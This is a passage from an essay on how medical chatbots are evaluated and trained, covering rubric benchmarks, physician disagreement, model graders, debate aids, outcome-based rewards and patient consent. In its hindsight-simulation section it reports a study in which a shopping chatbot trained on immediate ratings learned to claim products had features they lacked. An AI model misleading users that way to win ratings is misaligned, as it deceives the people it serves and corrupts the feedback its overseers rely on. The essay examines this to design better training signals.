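The best-known clinical check is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but rubrics can also supply a reward during training, and *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to use them this way.

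Suppose a rubric for the request for antibiotics gives an answer 8 points for saying that antibiotics don't work on colds, 5 for suggesting relief for the symptoms and 7 for explaining when to see a doctor, and subtracts 10 for recommending an antibiotic. The explained answer earns all 20 points, and the curt answer earns 8, or 40%. A fourth answer that repeats the explained one but adds that the patient could take amoxicillin to be safe loses 10 points and still earns 50%. Any threshold low enough to pass the curt answer would also pass this one. A serious error should therefore fail an answer regardless of its score.

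*InclusionMed* (2026) describes a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length because length can influence automatic grading. But its questions come from clinicians, so it is less useful for testing whether a chatbot gives patients good advice.

### How far physicians agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who mostly worked in pairs. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A HealthBench conversation has about ten criteria on average, so two physicians would disagree on roughly two of them if that rate held for all criteria. Those disagreements could easily determine whether an answer passes a threshold.

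Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely help, because differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Physicians disagreed most often about whether a chatbot should have asked for more context (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), the two judgments that matter most for the woman with the headache.

Missing information is one cause of disagreement between physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but only 13.2% of those with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed no more than usual (13.4%). Patients may therefore help clinicians agree by supplying facts, such as how fast the pain came on, even though they can't judge the answer. The effect is limited, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the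 variation in disagreement.

### Whether a model can apply the criteria

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on HealthBench about as often as physicians agree with one another. Other automatic graders do as well or better on some tasks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of criteria, while individual physicians matched a reference derived from their colleagues on 92.3%. But *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five clinical tasks, and none matched the level of agreement among physicians on all five. The three strongest models also disagreed with each other when scoring the same answers against the same rubric.

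DeLucia and colleagues report much worse results. They tested judge models on answers to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and on 1,281 HealthBench conversations. Across the models, the chance of rating a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

Even when a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they usually disagreed at least partly about what was missing. They identified the same main omission in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping ones in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one example, someone asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician identified the main omission as a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, whereas the model identified it as a list of symptoms that should make her stop and seek care. If a company had let the model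 rewrite the answer, the new version would still have lacked the clinician's warning.

These figures are limited because a model compared the reasons, and because GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, applied the physicians' criteria to each HealthBench answer. A model's extra concern may also be reasonable, as the symptoms in the pregnancy example arguably are. But the finding matters for any company that validates its grader by counting matching verdicts, because a grader can correctly identify incomplete answers and still train the chatbot to fix the wrong thing.

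The results were probably good in some cases and bad in others because the tasks differed. Checking whether an answer contains a warning that a physician has specified mostly requires reading, while working out which warning is missing requires clinical judgment. When DeLucia and colleagues gave the models the physicians' criteria for HealthBench, the models' scores rose to between 85% and 93%, although these figures were inflated because the comparison relied on a model applying the same criteria.

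It therefore seems sensible to have physicians write the criteria and models apply them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study outside medicine in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' made judges about 27% more accurate. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), however, rankings based on model-written rubrics agreed with individual clinicians' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with each other. That study graded software that drafts medical notes, and agreement was only moderate in both comparisons.

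### Helping lay raters judge

A company could also help lay users judge answers better, most modestly by showing them sources. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with a model's help. When they saw only the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, their accuracy was 79.3% where the model was right, compared with 71.3% without help. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy was no lower than without help. Showing more of the model's own judgment made people rely on it too much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that relevant passages from a source let people check answers faster without losing accuracy, while a model's explanations made them fast but less accurate.

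The app could show the man with the cold a guideline passage next to each answer, and he could see that the antibiotic answer contradicts it. But he couldn't use the passage to confirm that he has a cold and not pneumonia, so sources help most when the user's situation is already clear.

A critique points out what is wrong with an answer, and in a debate two models argue for opposite sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 members of the public, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim over three rounds, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate, but changed from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

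The Bangalore interviews left open whether people also follow bad explanations. In the single-adviser results, one-sided explanations were only somewhat more persuasive when they were true: 75% of participants changed their minds when the adviser argued correctly against their mistaken view, and 51% did when it argued wrongly against their correct view. Hearing an opposing argument gave people some protection. Sceptics gained as much from a debate as others did (from 62.0% to 69.0%), but they also did better with a single adviser, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant for them.

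A gain of seven percentage points is useful, but people who saw a debate still misjudged three in ten claims. Each session also took about 11 minutes, which a company could ask of paid lay raters but not of a sick patient. A single critique might achieve most of the benefit in less time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), it did so for models judging code and logic problems, provided that the critic was better at the task than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. A patient can check a claim that an answer ignored his allergy, but he has to trust the critic on whether a drug is safe.

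A company might want to test such methods cheaply by using models in place of lay judges, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, models imitating the participants were more accurate (78.5%) than the participants themselves. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people benefited from debates about scientific discoveries and weaker models didn't.

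### When clinicians can't tell either

Clinicians sometimes need help too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by almost five to one. But when a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer only 64.3% of the time, so physicians often failed to recognize a correct answer even when they were shown it.

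On HealthBench, physicians may already be near the limit of what they can judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but that by April 2025 newer models outscored physicians. This is OpenAI's own comparison, and the time physicians have to deliberate matters. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations in China, physicians who had that time scored higher than the strongest model. Before a company concludes that clinicians can't judge a pair of answers, it should give them more time, the missing facts and a specialist colleague.

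If clinicians still can't choose between two answers, the next step depends on why. If both are good, like two clear explanations of why a cold doesn't need antibiotics, it is safe to choose between them by users' ratings. If the choice depends on what a patient values, such as faster relief or less drowsiness, it is right to ask her preference, but her answer should apply only to her own treatment.

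Using patients' ratings to break ties in clinical scores is dangerous when one answer is better but nobody can yet tell which. Suppose two answers differ on whether a clear early scan is enough to rule out a bleed, and the clinical scores tie because specialists are divided. Patients' ratings would then decide which answer the chatbot learns to prefer, and patients would probably favor the one that spares them the usual next test, a needle in the spine. The company should leave such pairs out of training until it knows what happened to patients who followed each kind of advice.

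## Using later outcomes and tested decisions as the signal

A patient who can't judge an answer when she reads it may know much more a week later, after a scan or a visit to her doctor. A company can ask her to rate the answer then, or it can show raters the likely consequences of an answer before they rate it. It can also reward a chatbot when its users choose the right next step in a test case, regardless of their opinion of the answer. These signals are more closely tied to patients' health than a thumbs-up, but they cost more or depend on a good simulation.

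### Asking patients what happened

Suppose that before describing her symptoms, the woman with the headache agrees to let the company contact her again and train on what she reports. The next day the app asks how she feels, what she did and whether a doctor has diagnosed her. If she has given the company access to her medical records, it can check the diagnosis there. The company then matches her report to the conversation, decides which of the chatbot's answers influenced her, and uses the report to score that answer.

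Most patients drop out before this process ends. In a follow-up survey 14 days after the conversation, Tan and colleagues asked participants in Google's visit-preparation trial whether they had seen a doctor since and, if so, whether the visit had matched what the chatbot led them to expect. They invited participants to the survey through a notification in the app.

| | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
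| Included in the analysis | 866 | 100% |
| Survey completed right after the conversation | 460 | 53% |
| Follow-up survey completed | 95 | 11% |
| Follow-up survey completed after a visit | 59 | 7% |

Among the 59 people who had seen a clinician, 78% of those who had used a structured chatbot said the visit had matched their expectations, compared with 69% of the control group. With only 13 people in the control group, the difference would have had to be about 26 percentage points to be statistically significant. The two-week follow-up was too early for the 36 people who replied but had not yet seen a clinician. It would be far too late for a sudden headache, so an app should time its follow-up according to the problem.

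Missing replies can also make an answer look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 users read an answer that tells them to stay at home, and 950 recover while 50 get worse. If 12% of those who recover reply and 4% of those who get worse reply, the company receives 114 reports of recovery and 2 of getting worse. Only 1.7% of the replies report getting worse, although 5% of the users did.

If the same reply rates applied to every answer, all answers would look about a third as harmful as they are, and the company would still rank them correctly. But people who got worse after advice to stay at home may have deleted the app in anger, and those who died can't reply. If only 1 in 200 of these people replied, the answer would appear to harm 0.2% of its readers. A much safer answer that harms 1% of its readers would, with the original reply rates, appear to harm 0.3%, so the company would choose the more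 harmful answer.

Recovery is a poor signal even when everyone replies. The man with the cold will probably be well in two weeks whether he takes amoxicillin or rests, so a reward for recovery would give both answers the same high score. If the company randomly assigns users to answers and compares the groups, it can avoid crediting either answer with natural recoveries, since most people in both groups get better anyway. However, it can then learn only about groups of patients, and the difference between the groups may be tiny.

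Many users also don't follow the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers and found that 30 of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information had followed its advice. If half of all users follow the advice, and the others would fare the same whatever the chatbot told them, the average difference in outcomes between two answers is halved. The company then needs four times as many replies to detect it. Comparing only those who followed the advice wouldn't solve this, because a woman whose headache is getting worse is more likely to ignore a suggestion to stay at home.

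### Comparing a conversation with a later diagnosis

A diagnosis is more informative than a report of feeling better because it can reveal an illness the chatbot missed. Google researchers have compared chatbots' suggestions with diagnoses in two studies, which obtained the diagnoses in very different ways.

In the SymptomAI trial, Breda and colleagues asked Fitbit users at the end of the chat whether a health professional had already diagnosed their symptoms, and asked those without a diagnosis again two weeks later. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) supplied a usable diagnosis. An automatic grader matched that diagnosis to one of the chatbot's top five suggestions in about 78% of cases.

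Participants typed in their diagnoses themselves, and the team acknowledges that some may have been outdated or mistaken. Some people also knew their diagnosis before the conversation, which may have made the chatbot's task easier, since someone who knows she has gallstones also knows which pains to mention.

The team found that demographics and type of illness barely predicted who would report a diagnosis. This is encouraging, but reporting could still have depended on the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends rest and the patient never sees a doctor, there is no diagnosis to report, and the company may not find out if the advice was wrong.

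*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) obtained more reliable diagnoses by following patients at a primary-care clinic in Boston. In the study, 100 patients described their complaint to AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the records of the 98 patients who attended, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases.

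Even so, a diagnostic test confirmed only 46 of the 98 diagnoses. The other 52 rested on a clinician's judgment, in some cases because the complaint went away by itself. Before the visit, the clinic had also sent the treating clinicians AMIE's conversation, including its list of possible diagnoses. The clinicians reported reading it in 44 of the 60 cases for which they completed a survey, and in 57% of those they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

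A presumptive diagnosis may therefore partly repeat AMIE's suggestion. AMIE scored somewhat higher on presumptive diagnoses than on confirmed ones, but the difference was not significant, and illnesses that need no test may be easier to recognise. A company training on such data could use only confirmed diagnoses, but it would then learn little about minor illnesses.

The AMIE study was also missing many patients, even though follow-up was nearly complete. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, but only 100 patients finished a conversation with AMIE. Most of the missing patients never entered the study, whereas most of those missing from the SymptomAI trial's results took part but never reported a diagnosis.

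Rewarding a chatbot for including the final diagnosis would also encourage it to list more illnesses, even if patients found the longer list harder to use. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, its first three included the diagnosis in 75%, and its first seven in 90%. A patient also can't tell from a correct diagnosis alone how soon she needs help.

### Showing raters the consequences

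Real outcomes take weeks to arrive, so a company might simulate them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. In ordinary training, a rater compares two such conversations as soon as they end. In the hindsight version, the customer first decides what to buy and a simulator reveals whether the product meets the requirement, so the rater knows the outcome when comparing the conversations. During training, a large language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings.

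A chatbot can raise its immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic about a television, but this doesn't change the television's resolution. The team scored the actual benefit as −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if she bought nothing, and at most 1, for buying the cheapest suitable product. They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
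|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. People rated it as highly as the other chatbot until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between a misleading chatbot and a useful one.

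These results depend on a simulator that can predict the outcome. When the team replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, the benefit to simulated customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But it is easier to predict whether a television has 8K resolution than what will happen to the woman with the headache, which depends on whether she has a bleed and how it would develop. If the simulator treats headaches as harmless, it will show raters a woman who feels fine in the morning, and they will approve of the aspirin answer.

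Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors don't create an incentive for the chatbot to mislead people, as long as those errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. That condition is hard to meet in medicine, because the simulator would have to take the symptoms from the conversation, and the chatbot's questions affect which symptoms the patient mentions. If the chatbot never asked how quickly the pain began, the simulation would leave out the bleed. A company could avoid this by simulating the consequences from a case with a known diagnosis, regardless of what the patient typed.

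The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. The paper proves that if someone sees the outcome only N steps beyond the decision, her estimate of the difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 10, and the error can reach 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. If each step is a day, ten days might cover a cold but not untreated high blood pressure, which can take years to cause a stroke. Harm that distant counts only if γ is very close to 1, which requires a much longer simulation.

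### Scoring what people decide

If a company knows the right answer to a case, it can also reward good decisions directly. The Oxford trial provides most of the design. The company would randomly assign laypeople to versions of the chatbot, score each person's disposition against the one a panel of clinicians had agreed on, and use that score as the reward for the conversation.

This reward avoids several problems with later reports. Nobody has to wait for an outcome, a natural recovery can't make bad advice look good, and a comforting answer is rewarded only if it leads to the right choice. The reward also depends on whether the user understood the advice, which a clinician's score can't measure.

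The simplest reward is 1 if the user chooses the right level of care and 0 otherwise. But it would penalise treating a brain bleed at home no more than taking a cold to an emergency department. The company could instead subtract 10 points for treating an emergency at home and 1 for an unnecessary hospital visit. If the chance of an emergency is p, staying at home loses 10p points on average and going to hospital loses 1 − p, so hospital is the better choice when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the penalty for treating an emergency at home is 100 points, the threshold falls to about 1%. Clinicians have to choose these penalties carefully, because a high enough penalty for missed emergencies would teach the chatbot to send almost everyone to hospital.

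A single decision reveals little about the chatbot, because it also depends on what the person already knew. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version raises the share of correct dispositions from 43%, roughly the level in the Oxford trial, to 48%. The number of decisions it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2496) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550.

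The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With these values, the company needs about 3,100 decisions in total. If each participant works through two cases, the company needs only a little over half as many people. It needs slightly more decisions, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

By the same formula, a company that relied on patients' reports would need about 9,400 replies per answer to detect a fall in the rate of serious harm from 0.5% to 0.25%. At the reply rate in Google's visit-preparation trial, collecting that many replies would take about 85,000 conversations per answer.

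Breda and colleagues paid people $4 each for a supplementary survey about recent illnesses. At $4 a decision, comparing two versions would cost about $12,400, plus the clinicians' time. A longer conversation would presumably cost more. Clinicians are the more expensive part. The SymptomAI team's clinicians spent over 250 hours evaluating 517 conversations, about half an hour on each. But a panel has to agree on a test case only once, and hundreds of people can then use it.

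A large company could easily afford to test every major version this way. It could also buy 100,000 decisions for about $400,000 and train a reward model on them. But it would need hundreds of different cases and would have to keep some out of training. Otherwise, the chatbot might learn the right dispositions for the training cases without giving better advice on others.

Simulated users would be far cheaper, but in the Oxford trial they did better than real people and poorly predicted which cases people found difficult. The best evidence for them comes from Liang and colleagues, whose chatbot learned entirely from simulated customers and then helped real ones. However, the real participants could only ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and they read replies prepared in advance. The study therefore didn't test what happens when users forget a symptom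 or ask a misleading question, as real patients do.

Even human actors are an imperfect substitute for real patients. Brodeur and colleagues report that patients tended to rate AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies. A company could use simulated users to reject clearly bad versions, but it should test the remaining ones on people before trusting the result.

### Consent and experiments on sick people

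The rules on collecting outcomes depend on who collects them and where. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a company whose chatbot people use on their own. If a patient has her records sent to such an app, HIPAA usually stops protecting that copy. Some states go further, such as Washington, whose My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs. The European Union's data-protection law treats health data as a special category that companies may use only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. A follow-up survey meant for training a model would probably need its own consent under both the Washington and EU laws.

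Brodeur and colleagues worked with a hospital, so they obtained each patient's written consent and HIPAA authorisation. Hospital staff removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them. Even so, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential. People with such doubts may be less willing to answer a company's follow-up questions, which would make the missing replies harder to correct for.

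Consent to research also doesn't cover training. The SymptomAI team promised participants that it would use their data only for the purposes in the study's protocol. A company that wants to use patients' outcomes as a training reward has to tell them so before it collects the data.

Companies already run A/B tests that give different models to different users. These tests are experiments on sick people, even if nobody measures their health afterwards. US federal rules on human research mainly cover studies that the government conducts or funds, so a company can often run such a test without an ethics board's approval. Google nevertheless obtained a board's approval and participants' consent for all three of its studies.

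Measuring outcomes would at least show whether one group fared worse, but some comparisons would still be indefensible, such as telling people with sudden headaches to take aspirin in order to count how many die. Randomly assigning patients to one of two answers is defensible when both answers pass the clinical threshold and specialists don't know which is better, as with the two answers about whether a clear early scan rules out a bleed.

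Patients also need protection during the study. A doctor watched every conversation with AMIE and never had to stop one, but stepped in to comment in three, once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care. No company could have doctors watch conversations with hundreds of millions of users, but its app can respond to what patients report. If the woman replies the next day that her headache is worse, the app must record her answer and tell her to get emergency help. That may save her life, but even if she recovers, the company should count the original advice as a failure.

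To protect vulnerable patients, Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Tan and colleagues excluded pregnancy, mental illness and sexually transmitted infections. A reward based only on such studies would include no direct evidence about some of the conditions where bad advice is most dangerous. Scenario studies can cover these conditions without putting patients at risk.
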